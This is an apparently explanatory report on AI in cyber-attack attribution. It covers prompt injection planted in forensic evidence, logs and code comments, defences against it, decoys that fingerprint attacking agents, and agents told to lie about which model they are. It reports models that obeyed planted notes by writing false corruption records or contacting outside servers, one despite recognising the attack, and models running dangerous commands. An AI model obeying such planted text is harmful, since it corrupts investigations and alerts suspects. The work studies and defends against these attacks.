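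A single sentence can be both a claim about the evidence and an instruction to the model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note claiming that someone has already verified a file as irrelevant. An examiner reads this as a claim to check, while a model may treat it as an instruction to skip the file. Nobody can reliably predict from the wording how a model will treat the note, because language models, unlike database software, cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

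### Arguing over each technique in a report

A few falsely reported techniques can change an attribution. In the earlier comparison of groups A and B, a system that accepted two such techniques, both found only in B's profile, would shift the odds towards B by a factor of 9.

*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) describes a system that makes several models debate an ATT&CK technique before accepting it. It uses three small OpenAI models, each of which reads the whole report and lists the techniques it finds. Each is fine-tuned to justify its answers differently. One has to quote the phrase that shows the technique, another has to rule out a similar technique, and the third must first reconstruct the order of events.

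The system accepts any technique that all three models list. For each of the others, the models use evidence from the text to generate arguments for and against the claim that the technique appears in the report. They can also generate counterarguments to one another's arguments. A fourth model sorts the arguments and gives each a score from 0 to 1.

A formula called DF-QuAD then combines the scores. As *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out, it first merges the supporting arguments into one force and the attacking arguments into another:

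combined force = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × …

A single argument has a force equal to its score. The claim starts from a base of 0.5, and the stronger side moves it up or down:

final score, if support is stronger = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

final score, if attack is stronger = base × (1 − (attack − support))

Suppose one argument with a score of 0.8 supports a technique, and two arguments with scores of 0.4 and 0.3 attack it. The attacks have a combined force of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.58) = 0.61, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system accepts the technique. If the support scored only 0.5 and a single attack scored 0.7, the final score would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40, and the system would reject it.

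*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), which used the formula to check factual claims, points out that the same scores always produce the same result. But a language model assigns the scores, and the formula can't correct a bad score.

Analysts can at least see which arguments decided the outcome. For a report on a malware campaign called Horabot, one model wrongly argued that there was no evidence of DLL side-loading, in which a legitimate program loads a malicious library. Another model disputed that argument, and the technique's final score was 0.912.

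The formula also treats the arguments as independent. Suppose a planted sentence leads one model to make a supporting argument that scores 0.5, while an opposing argument scores 0.6. The final score is 0.45, so the system rejects the technique. If all three models cite the same sentence and each supporting argument scores 0.5, their combined score is 0.875 and the final score is 0.64, so the system accepts the technique. This is the same problem as five reports from one source, but within a single system. Counting all arguments based on the same passage as one would prevent it.

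### How ARBITRA coped with tampered reports

Jin and Shin tested the system on 31 reports from TRAM2, a public collection in which people have labelled the attack techniques. They then tampered with the reports in three ways, keeping the original labels as the answer key. They created conflicting claims by inserting sentences, written in the style of an analyst, that linked the malware or group to techniques not in the key. They contaminated reports by mixing in sentences from unrelated ones, and hid true evidence by rewording descriptions of the attack to remove revealing terms and tool names.

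The table shows precision, including results for the three fine-tuned models tested on their own. The last column averages each system's relative loss across the three kinds of tampering.

| System | Original | Conflicting claims | Text from other reports | Reworded evidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITRA | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.657 | 0.696 | 7.0% |
| Model that quotes evidence | 0.605 | 0.543 | 0.502 | 0.633 | 7.5% |
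| Model that rules out alternatives | 0.573 | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 7.7% |
| Model that reconstructs the attack | 0.662 | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.613 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.335 | 0.266 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 14.0% |

In relative terms, ARBITRA lost about half as much precision as GPT-5.5, as Jin and Shin emphasise, but under conflicting claims the absolute losses were similar, at 6.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Two of the fine-tuned models, used on their own, lost only slightly more than ARBITRA, so much of the robustness may come from the training and not from the arguments. With three models that had no special training, ARBITRA lost about 13% of its precision on average, close to GPT-5.5's loss.

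Training also explains much of the difference on the original reports. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini to give answers without reasons or arguments raised its precision from 0.317 to 0.676. TRAM2's labels cover just 50 techniques. The fine-tuned models had learned from reports labelled this way, but GPT-5.5 had not.

This advantage disappeared on another collection, which covers 115 techniques. The two versions of ARBITRA trained to give reasons had F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.36 there, while two untrained versions scored 0.49 and 0.65. The trained versions might also do worse when an investigator is studying a group with unfamiliar methods.

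The debate did help the system keep techniques that were really in the report. When Jin and Shin replaced it with a single judgement by GPT-4o-mini, precision under conflicting claims hardly changed, at 0.644, but recall fell from 0.576 to 0.475.

Reworded evidence still reduced ARBITRA's recall from 0.635 to 0.545, so the system missed roughly one in seven of the techniques it would otherwise have found. If none of the models detects a technique, they won't debate it. An attacker who wants to avoid blame could therefore do more damage by rewording a report than by adding false claims to it.

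Asking a model to quote its evidence gives limited protection against misleading text. Adding text from other reports reduced the precision of the model that quotes evidence by 17%, while its recall rose slightly. The model probably quoted real sentences about the wrong attack. A quotation proves that a sentence is in the document, but the sentence may still be false or describe another incident. A forger could also insert convincing but invented log excerpts for the models to quote.

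### Argument scoring in other tasks

Scoring arguments doesn't always improve a model's decisions. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested an existing argument-scoring method on six collections of debates and discussions. It was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that answered directly. Their own method, which builds the arguments from what each speaker said, was right 78% of the time.

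Han and colleagues designed a method that uses credibility to resolve conflicts between items of evidence. When two items contradict each other, the more credible one defeats the other. The method first accepts every undefeated item. It then accepts any item whose opponents have all been defeated by accepted items, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The model is told which items were accepted before it answers. When it was given only the accepted items, it did better in all six of their fact-checking tests than when it answered directly from the sources.

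Suppose report A has a credibility of 0.9 and contradicts report B, which has 0.6. Report B in turn contradicts an anonymous post, C, which has 0.3. The method accepts A, rejects B and then accepts C, because only B contradicted it. Investigators should take C's acceptance to mean only that no credible source has contradicted it. Otherwise, an anonymous false claim could gain weight merely because the report contradicting it was wrong about something else.

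### Three readers of the same evidence

When investigators seize a suspect's computer, the examiner has to read its contents closely, even though the suspect controlled nearly all of them. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three readers of such evidence: ordinary tools that extract text and metadata, the human examiner, and the language model. Each may read the same file differently, which the researchers call the perception gap.

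An examiner who opens a document in a viewer can't see white text on a white page, but a tool extracts it and the model reads it. Conversely, a model that receives only text misses words in a photograph that the examiner can easily see. Other information is available to the reader but can't be judged without a comparison. For example, the location stored in a photograph's metadata may look plausible until someone notices that it doesn't match the scene.

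The software also affects what text reaches the examiner and the model. An examiner who reads the extracted text instead of the formatted page will see the white text. If the tools can recognise words in images, the model receives those words too.

An instruction planted in the evidence is most dangerous when the model reads it and the examiner doesn't, because human review won't catch it. When there are too many files, the examiner may also miss it by relying on the model's summary instead of opening every file.

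### Three demonstrations on seized devices

Breitinger and colleagues planted plain-text notes in copies of disks that contained made-up evidence. They connected a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, to Autopsy, a widely available forensic program, so that the model could search and read files but not change them. They ran each demonstration once and did not hide any of the notes.

In the first demonstration, the disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses. A note written to look like the output of image-recognition software mislabeled the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction to discard the earlier label. When the examiner asked whether there were any pictures of rhinoceroses, the model answered no and cited the note. The model could not view the photographs because the connection delivered every file as text.

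In the second demonstration, the researchers also gave the model permission to write files. The model followed instructions in a planted note and recorded on the examiner's computer that the disk copy was badly corrupted and its data unreliable. A suspect could use such a record to discredit the investigation.

In the third, the model had network access and contacted an outside address named in a note. Such a request could alert a suspect that investigators are examining the device. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the note might be an attack, but the model made the request anyway, so a defence that depends on the model recognising an attack would have failed.

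These runs show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. In broader testing, the attacks often failed because the model never found or opened the note. Larger models also complied less often. The researchers suggest that a vulnerable model has to be capable enough to find the note but not to recognise the deception. They have not yet tested large commercial models.

The researchers list blaming someone else among an attacker's possible aims, but they did not try it in any of the demonstrations. The first demonstration comes closest, because the model adopted a false conclusion from planted text. A group that planted a note blaming a rival would need the model to accept the note in the same way, although an examiner would probably check a culprit's name more carefully than a photograph's label.

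### Planted text in logs and program code

An attacker can leave text on a device without controlling it. Servers routinely record the web address a visitor requests or the user name in a failed login, so an attacker can write into the log just by connecting. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single request can therefore contain both evidence of an attack and an instruction to ignore it.

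Researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, on artificial log entries. Blunt orders to ignore its instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless. False claims of authority, such as text made to look like a message from a security administrator, did so in 68% of cases when there was no defence. Summaries were even easier to manipulate. Text that imitated the log's own formatting made the model omit the attack, play it down or call it harmless in 96% of summaries.

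In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that diagnose and repair cloud systems. Shah planted 32 commands in logs and error reports, most of them disguised as routine repair instructions, and tested each one five times per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, while GPT-4o did in 52.5% of trials and Llama 3.3 70B did in 86.2%.

Planted text has much less effect in some other tasks, such as checking code for security flaws. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one security flaw. Thornton then added comments falsely claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. The share of flaws each model found changed by at most about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Comments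 that cited named reviewers or real security standards worked no better.

Thornton wrote the comments in advance and didn't adapt them to the models. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four other systems and adapted the comments to each one, using its explanations of its verdicts. The systems then missed more than 90% of the flaws they had previously found, although a single fixed comment rarely worked. In one of the four, several models debate the code, and that system changed its verdict in every case. Debate therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who can practise on the system.

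A code reviewer can compare a comment with the code beside it, but an investigator often has nothing in the same file that could disprove a statement about who operated a server. Models may therefore be easier to mislead about attribution than Thornton's results imply. Qian's small test with planted attributions, described earlier, also suggests this.

### Marking text as untrusted

The simplest defence is to label all evidence as data before the model reads it. The software can put markers around each file or log field and tell the model that nothing inside them is an instruction. Breitinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of marking reduced the success rate of prompt injections from over 50% to below 2%. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them, so the software should change them from case to case.

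Marking helped less in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. They also combined marking with a filter that removed suspicious phrases, or with a fixed set of permitted answers. The table shows the average success rate of their four kinds of injection.

| Defence | Labelling events | Writing summaries | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Marking | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
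| Marking and a phrase filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Two of the four kinds of attack rarely worked even without a defence, so the averages understate how often the most successful attacks worked. When the model labelled events, marking alone reduced the success rate of false claims of authority from 68% to 15%. When the model was also limited to fixed answers, the rate was 33%. A model limited to fixed answers can't repeat planted text, but it can still choose the wrong answer.

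Marking text as untrusted offers little protection against false statements. When the software labels everything in the case this way, the label doesn't help the model distinguish true evidence from false.

### Detecting injections

A detector can scan text for injected commands before the model reads it. Shah tested three detectors on 32 commands planted in log entries. Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. All three detected the same text when it stood alone, but the surrounding log entries made them miss it.

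Some detectors instead test whether a text can divert a model from its task. They give a model a known task along with the suspicious text, and flag the text if the model doesn't complete the task. Breitinger and colleagues point out that this test can't detect false statements, because they contain no instructions and the model still completes the task.

A model may also detect planted text and still run commands it shouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of Shah's trials but ran a dangerous command other than the planted one in 19% of all its trials. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and ran the rest.

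Removing suspicious text has drawbacks too. When Thornton deleted all comments from the programs, DeepSeek's model found 89% of the flaws instead of 93%, apparently because it had lost useful context. Wu and Nita-Rotaru removed only the comments that a model couldn't verify from the code, and fewer than 3% of their strongest comments still got through and worked. But investigators can't routinely delete statements they can't verify, because many of their leads begin as such statements.

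The wording or position of planted text may help identify its author, so investigators should preserve the original and remove suspicious passages only from the copy the model reads. They can then run the analysis with and without each passage. If the result changes, someone needs to check whether the passage was a legitimate clue or an attempt to steer the model.

Breitinger and colleagues also suggest planting a harmless test instruction before an investigation begins to see whether the system follows it. This can reveal that a system is vulnerable, but a system that doesn't follow one instruction may still follow another.

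### Limiting what the model can do

An agent that can only read files can't write a false record or contact a suspect, even if the evidence contains instructions to do so. This restriction follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving software only the permissions it needs. Investigators can isolate the machine from the network and give the model read-only access to a single case folder.

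The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a written instruction isn't enough. When Shah told the models to report findings and run no fixes, most almost never ran a planted command, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran one in 30% of trials. Shah recommends that a person approve every command that changes a system, but Breitinger and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests become a weak safeguard when the examiner can allow everything with one click.

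Least privilege protects the investigator's computers but does not prevent a wrong conclusion. The model needed only permission to read the files to give the photographs a false label, and it would need no more than that to give a false attribution.

### Comparing what each reader saw

To find perception gaps, investigators can record the text that the tools extracted from a file, the page as the examiner would see it, and the data that reached the model. Software can then flag the differences. For a document, it could recognise the words on an image of the page and compare them with the extracted text. Words that appear only in the extracted text are worth checking, although many will have an innocent explanation.

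Investigators can sometimes counter misleading text by giving the model evidence it was missing. When Breitinger and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B the photographs of the rhinoceroses, it flagged that the note contradicted them. Supplying the photographs defeated the attack for only one of the two models they tried.

The comparison should also show whether the model received the whole file. If a file is longer than the model can process at once, the software may cut off the end without warning. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that models detected malicious code in only 12% to 18% of files larger than 3 MB, with or without misleading comments. Even when large files did fit, models had trouble finding a few malicious lines among so much harmless code. Analysing such files in sections would help with both problems, but could separate clues that make sense only together.

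Comparing what different readers saw can't expose misleading text that was visible to all of them, as the notes in the three demonstrations were. A convincing false statement may deceive the examiner as well as the model.

### Tying every finding to an artefact

Investigators can require the model to link each finding to an artefact (a particular file, log entry or other item of evidence), so that an examiner can open it and judge how well it supports the finding. In the first demonstration, the model's answer about two photographs included a reference to the note it was based on. An examiner who opened the note would have seen that the answer came from a text file.

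The link should also record who could have written the artefact. In a server log, for example, the server's own software records when a connection arrived, but the visitor chooses the user name in a failed login. A finding that depends only on text the attacker chose should have very little weight in an attribution, even if the model quotes that text accurately.

Ordinary software can check some findings independently. When Thornton gave the models the results of conventional code-scanning tools and asked them to verify each one, the models found 96.9% of the flaws, the best result among four defences. The test favoured this method, because Thornton had already confirmed that such tools could detect every flaw in the collection. In an attribution, investigators could similarly check a claimed date, file hash or connection against the original records rather than the model's summary of them.

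A summary can omit an attack even if every sentence correctly references an artefact. To catch omissions, the software can give the model a numbered list of the serious alerts, require an explanation for each, and reject any report that skips one. The model could still explain an alert incorrectly, but the examiner would at least know the alert existed.

A false statement in a real artefact can also pass this check, since the reference to the artefact is accurate. The examiner then has to test the statement against records that the attacker couldn't have written, such as logs from a separate network sensor.

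## Identifying the AI model and software behind an attack

When an AI agent carries out an attack, investigators can ask which model chose the actions and which harness ran it, as well as who gave the orders. In July 2026, AI agents spent four days mapping 21 Taiwanese government systems and took over at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security company Dream found that the attacker had combined two open-source agent frameworks, but it could not determine which model the frameworks used (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes another campaign, in which researchers at Palo Alto Networks could identify the model, DeepSeek, and the harness, Hermes Agent, because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

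### What the name of a model is worth

Many people can use the same model, so identifying it is usually weak evidence of who was responsible. Suppose a group uses a certain model in 60% of its AI-run attacks and other attackers use it in 30% of theirs. Even if investigators identify the model with certainty, this only doubles the odds that the group was responsible. If those odds were 1 to 9 beforehand, the probability rises from 10% to about 18%.

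A rare combination of model and harness is better evidence. If the group used it in 30% of its attacks and other attackers used it in 3% of theirs, the ratio would be 10. A privately modified model that nobody else had would be stronger evidence, much like custom malware. But a group can change models in an afternoon, so an unfamiliar model does not rule the group out.

Pasquini and colleagues want defenders to identify models and harnesses so that they can track them across attacks and test their defences against the software attackers actually use. Knowing the model can also help investigators find a company that has records of the attack.

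### Decoys that draw out a model's habits

The usual way to identify a model is to give it chosen questions or tasks. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does this with coding agents, using tasks that show how an agent checks its work, recovers from failures and handles conflicts between a specification and its tests. The harness hides some of what the model writes but also produces a record of actions that investigators can compare. The method is for customers who want to check which model a service is running. An attack's victim can't give the attacker's agent a test, but can choose what the agent finds when it breaks in.

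Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that an agent can get through only by revealing something about itself. One appears to hold credentials for a set of electrical substations. To connect, the agent must state which model it is using. It must then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before the service releases the credentials. Both requirements resemble ordinary company procedure.

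The agents often gave several names, and in 32% of runs at least one was false, usually the name of a retired model or a placeholder. The first name an agent gave was right in 76% of runs. The researchers instead used the first name that had the correct form and was not on their list of common false answers, and this name was right in 89% of runs.

The documents provide separate evidence. Software counts short sequences of characters in them, gives rarer sequences more weight, and compares the result with a stored profile of each known model. Creating a profile for a new model takes only a few sample attacks.

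The researchers tested 15 models on three popular harnesses. They also tested one of the models, Claude Opus 5, on Claude Code. The agents had seven kinds of task, such as stealing data or getting in unnoticed. The table shows how often the system identified the right model on the two decoys that collected both names and documents. The combined method identifies the model from the declared name if that name is valid, and otherwise from the writing.

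| Decoy and evidence | Familiar tasks and harnesses | New kind of task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation credentials: declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Substation credentials: writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Substation credentials: combined | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Change-approval desk: declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Change-approval desk: writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Change-approval desk: combined | 92% | 92% | 92% |

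The writing contains useful evidence, since guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But adding it to the declared names raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points, so the accuracy of about 90% depends mostly on agents giving their real names.

A separate decoy identified the harness by testing how it hides passwords in text before the model reads it, how long it lets a slow command run, and whether it runs several commands at once. The researchers had worked out the expected behaviour in advance, largely from the harnesses' source code. Their rules picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. In about half of these successes, the evidence favoured the correct harness but did not prove it, because the model could have caused the same behaviour. An attacker could also change a harness's default settings, and the researchers did not test their rules against such changes.

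Investigators could instead plant a prompt injection that instructs the agent to report its model. Pasquini and colleagues tested both the decoy and the injection on five models. The decoy obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection in none of 30. Every agent that received the injection recognised it, and many then concluded that the machine was a trap.

A small trial on the internet has already recorded real attacks, including one that the researchers attribute to DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Their experiments included neither that model nor that harness, so the system presumably relied on what the agent declared about itself. That would be hard to verify without the attacker's records.

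### Agents told to lie

To test deliberate concealment, the researchers told agents running six models to give the name of a different, real model, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, as did the accuracy of the combined method, which accepts any valid name. The accuracy of identifying models from the agents' writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

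Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting the model name an agent declares only if the database has a writing profile for that model. This raised the combined accuracy on agents that gave false names from 8% to 79%. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models outside the database. An agent told to name one of the 15 known models would pass this check, and the system would attribute the attack to the model the attacker chose.

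Comparing the writing with the declared model's profile would be a better check, but it would also cast doubt on many true names, since identification from writing alone was correct only about half of the time in the main test. The agents were also told to lie about their names but were not told to disguise their writing.

### When output can't single out a model

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) examines what anyone could, in principle, learn from a model's output. The paper treats a model as the set of all texts it can produce. Suppose model A can produce texts 1, 2 and 3, and model B can produce texts 2, 3 and 4. If investigators have seen only texts 2 and 3, either model could be the source. They would need to see text 1 to rule out B, or text 4 to rule out A.

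The theory they use, which Gold introduced in 1967, is about whether investigators who eventually see every text the model can produce will settle on the right model and stop changing their minds. They can if they are choosing from a finite list of models that each produce a different set of texts. Suppose a third model, C, can produce all four texts. After seeing texts 1, 2 and 3, investigators should guess A, and switch to C if text 4 appears. Their final guess will be right, but if it is A, they can never be certain that text 4 won't appear later.

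With infinitely many candidates, identification can fail. For example, the candidates might be one model that writes texts of any length and a separate model for every possible word limit. If the longest text so far has 500 words, it could have come from the unlimited model or from the one with a limit of 500. Investigators who always guess a limited model will never identify the unlimited one. If they switch to the unlimited model, they may be wrong, and no later text will reveal the mistake.

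Cebrian and colleagues also prove a new result: when two models can produce exactly the same texts with different probabilities, no method is guaranteed to find the right model if an adversary controls the order and frequency of the texts. The adversary only has to make sure that every possible text appears eventually. In their example, every text is a row of x's. Their formulas imply that the first model writes an odd number of x's half of the time and the second does so five times in six, but the adversary can hide this difference by changing how often each text appears.

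In the 2026 journal version, Cebrian and colleagues say that identifying a model in realistic settings is "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". This goes further than the proof. As they acknowledge, investigators could tell the two models apart over time if the texts were ordinary random samples. An odd number of x's is 5/3 times as likely from the second model as from the first, and an even number is 1/3 times as likely. A typical sample of 20 texts from the second model contains about 17 odd ones and 3 even ones, so:

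likelihood ratio = (5/3)¹⁷ × (1/3)³ ≈ 219

Twenty texts are therefore strong evidence about which of the two supposedly indistinguishable models wrote them. Cebrian and colleagues are wrong to infer that if identification fails with unlimited data, it will surely fail with less. Their adversary removes information that an ordinary sample contains.

The impossibility result is compatible with the decoys' success. It rules out a method that always eventually identifies the right model. Pasquini and colleagues had a short list of candidates and accepted being wrong about one time in ten. They also chose what the agents had to write and refined the decoys to bring out differences between models. The theory is more relevant when the attacker controls what investigators see, for example by rewriting a model's output or leaving only one short message.

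A more practical problem is the number of candidate models. Cebrian and colleagues counted 359 models and 112 datasets released by January 2025. Training each open model further on any one of those datasets could produce more than 30,000 possible models, and that number has doubled about every six months. Allowing up to three datasets per model brings the total close to 10 million.

Most of these models don't exist, and a modified model may keep enough of the original's traits for investigators to recognise its family. But Pasquini and colleagues did not test attacker-modified models. Their writing classifier also always picks the closest known model, so it would misidentify any model missing from its database.

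### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

If the attacker uses a model through its provider, the provider may have records that the victim lacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and called the group behind it GTG-1002.

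The attackers mostly used common open-source tools, so a victim's logs would have contained little distinctive evidence. Anthropic, however, could see the instructions behind the attack, including the operators' claim to Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic could also connect attacks on different victims, who might not have known that they shared an attacker. At the campaign's peak, thousands of requests arrived at a rate of several per second. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved important steps such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

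Provider records can still be misleading, because Claude's output sometimes included exaggerated or invented findings, such as passwords that didn't work. A report of a theft in the model's output therefore does not prove that the theft happened.

The report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gives no evidence for this. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attribution. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups and that the targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took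 weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

The working hours are weak evidence, since any patient impostor can keep office hours and observe the relevant holidays. The infrastructure overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details needed to judge them.

Critics also objected that the report contained no indicators. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations could have used these to check whether the same attackers had targeted them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained no actionable intelligence. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Those organisations could therefore check some evidence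 that was not available to the public.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose provider was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. An impostor who wanted China to be blamed would also have wanted to be seen. Saade did not suggest that the hackers were impostors, and the odd choice of model alone is little evidence that they were.

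### When account records point to the wrong person

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is more open. It publishes indicators for several groups and shows how much a provider can learn about individual operators. Anthropic knew what two of the Chinese students who were producing exploits were studying, and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. These details help identify the operators but don't point to a sponsor.

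The provider also sees many more cases than any single victim does. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

But an account's owner may have nothing to do with the attack. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and the criminals' activity then appears under the customer's name. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners'. An attacker could also frame a company by using a key stolen from it. Investigators therefore need to check where the requests came from and whether they fit the customer's normal use.

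Even the attacker may be wrong about which model he is using. Anthropic describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. An agent that used such a service could report the wrong model even if the attacker had not tried to disguise it.

### Open models and copied fingerprints

If an attacker downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, no provider has records of what it did. Investigators then have only the traces left on the victim's systems, unless they can seize the attacker's machine or the attacker exposes it by mistake. If the attacker rents access to an open model, the hosting company may have logs but may not share them. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models don't report misuse. Lee also cites the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which found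 that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models.

An attacker who uses an open model can also train it to behave like another one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied this as a form of fraud in which a provider sells a cheap model as an expensive one. They trained small models to pass as larger ones from the same family. The imitations passed in 76% to 95% of tests against LLMmap, an identification method that Pasquini helped design. They passed in 59% to 71% of tests against a second method and 23% to 60% against a third.

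Imitations of a model from a different family almost never fooled LLMmap, but more than 95% of the time they fooled a classifier that identifies a model by its ordinary writing. That classifier is the closest of the three to the writing check in the decoys, so attackers may also be able to forge an agent's writing.

The models in these experiments were small and old, and Zhang and colleagues assumed the imitator knew how the test worked and what kinds of questions to expect. They also prove, under simplified assumptions, that this kind of limited training can't make a small model match a larger one on every input. A defender who keeps changing the decoy documents would therefore be harder to fool than one who reuses the same ones. Pasquini and colleagues have published their code, so attackers can practise on the existing decoys, but defenders can also use it to generate new ones.

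Provider records can help expose an imitation. If an agent's text resembles Claude's and identifies the agent as Claude, investigators can ask Anthropic whether any account sent matching requests at the time of the attack. A match would be strong evidence that the model was Claude. The lack of a match would be suspicious but wouldn't prove forgery, because the attacker might have used Claude through another company's service whose records Anthropic can't see.

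## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

An investigation often produces several clues that point to the same group. Suppose three clues each have a likelihood ratio of 10, and the prior odds that the group is responsible are 1 to 20. Multiplying the ratios gives 1,000, so the odds become 50 to 1 and the probability 98%. Multiplying is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that, whoever carried out the attack, finding one clue doesn't change the chance of finding the others. If an imitator could have copied all three from one public profile, they count as one clue, so the odds are 10 to 20 and the probability is 33%.

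### How dependent clues combine

To allow for dependence, investigators judge each clue in the light of those they have already counted:

combined ratio = ratio of clue 1 × ratio of clue 2, given clue 1 × ratio of clue 3, given clues 1 and 2

If the first clue makes the other two certain no matter who is responsible, the other two have ratios of 1. Their ratios can also fall below 1. Suppose the suspect leaves each clue in 60% of attacks, independently of the others. Other attackers plant all three clues to frame the suspect in 5% of their attacks, and each clue also turns up by coincidence in about 1%. Each clue alone has a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.06, or 10. But the suspect leaves all three in only 21.6% of attacks, compared with 5% for everyone else, so all three together have a ratio of 4.3, which is lower than the ratio for the first clue alone.

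| Assumption about the three clues | Combined ratio | Probability that the suspect is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 98% |
| One always brings the other two | 10 | 33% |
| Forgers plant all three, but the suspect often omits some | 4.3 | 18% |

In the last case, finding every clue is weaker evidence than finding one clue before checking for the others. Real groups rarely show every trait in their profile, so a perfect match can be suspicious.

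Clues can also depend on one another even when nobody has forged them. A language model that recognises a string associated with Lazarus may interpret an ambiguous log entry as a Lazarus technique. Investigators can reduce this risk by having one model list the techniques without seeing the string or any group's name, then comparing the list with group profiles.

### Listing rivals and removing sources

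The investigator should begin by listing rival explanations. The list should include a framing of the leading suspect and an attack by an unknown group, because software that compares only known groups can never output either one. The investigator should then sort the clues by origin, note who could have forged each one, and group those that one forger could have taken from the same report.

In this invented case, the investigator starts with a 10% probability that group A is responsible, 10% that someone is framing A, and 80% that an unknown group is responsible. The table shows how likely each kind of evidence is under each explanation.

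| Evidence | A did it | Someone framed A | Unknown group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware traits described in public reports | 50% | 80% | 1% |
| Contact with a server of A's that no report mentions | 40% | 4% | 1% |
| A victim that A would want to attack | 60% | 30% | 20% |

Assuming the sources are independent, the investigator multiplies each explanation's initial probability by its three percentages, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. Repeating the calculation, leaving out one source each time, shows which source the conclusion depends on.

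| Evidence used | A did it | Someone framed A | Unknown group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 92% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Without the malware | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Without the server | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| Without the choice of victim | 86% | 14% | Under 1% |

The malware matches A well, but leaving it out of the analysis hardly changes the result. Without the server evidence, A is only slightly more likely than not to be responsible. The investigator should therefore check whether the connection record is genuine and whether anyone had broken into A's server, as Turla did with its Iranian victims' servers.

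Removing one source at a time can miss a problem when two sources share an origin, because each still supports the conclusion without the other. Investigators therefore need to group copied reports before they start. Software can also test removing every pair of sources. Investigators should fix the percentages before the first run, or they may adjust them to protect an answer they favour.

### An argumentation model for cyber attribution

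*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016) uses formal logic to handle conflicting clues. The researchers knew who was responsible for every attack because their data came from a contest at the 2013 DEF CON hacking conference, where 20 teams attacked one another's servers and the organisers recorded the traffic. The data contained about 10 million attacks and a million different exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw.

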